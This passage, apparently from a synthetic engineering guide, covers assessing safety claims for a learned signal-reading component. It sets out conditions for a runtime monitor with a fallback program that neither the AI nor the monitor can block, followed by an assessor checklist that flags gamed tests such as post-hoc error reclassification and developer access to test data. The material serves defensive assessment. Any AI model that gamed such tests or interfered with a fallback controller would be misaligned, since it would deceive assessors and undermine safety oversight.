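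- The monitor notices in time when the equipment is leaving its safe range.
- The older program can bring it back from there.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can prevent the older program from doing so.

This suits equipment that already has a working control program. It helps less with the signal reader, which has no such program to fall back on.

### A checklist for assessors

Answering the first three questions in the table requires only documents, and the answers would have been enough to reject the submission. The other questions take longer, and a developer should be able to answer them before starting a large test.

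| Question | Evidence that answers it | Sign that something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which outputs count as dangerous errors? | A written definition from before the test | Someone reclassified an error as harmless after seeing it |
| What limit applies to the learned part, and in what unit? | A calculation from the function's SIL, the demand rate and the learned part's share | An on-demand limit for a function that acts every hour, or a limit per image |
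| What is one case? | A list of cases with date, place and vehicle | The submission gives the number of images but not the number of journeys |
| Did the testers fix the number of cases and the pass rule in advance? | A dated test plan with the permitted number of errors | The test became longer after an error |
| Is the tested version the one that will enter service? | Matching fingerprints of all files, and a test on the same type of computer | The test ran on a development machine, or the version numbers differ |
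| Who has had access to the test data? | The custodian's record of every use | Developers can describe individual test cases |
| Does the sample match operation? | A comparison with timetables, weather records and the list of lines | A season, a line or a type of signal is missing |
| Where do the correct answers come from? | A source that does not depend on the camera, and a check of every disagreement | A similar network proposed the labels, or nobody has ever found a wrong one |
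| Which recordings did the testers leave out? | A count of all recordings, with a reason for each exclusion | Most of the exclusions are from bad weather or darkness |
| What happens after a change to the model or its surroundings? | A procedure for new tests, and monitoring in service | The claim includes cases or hours from an earlier version |
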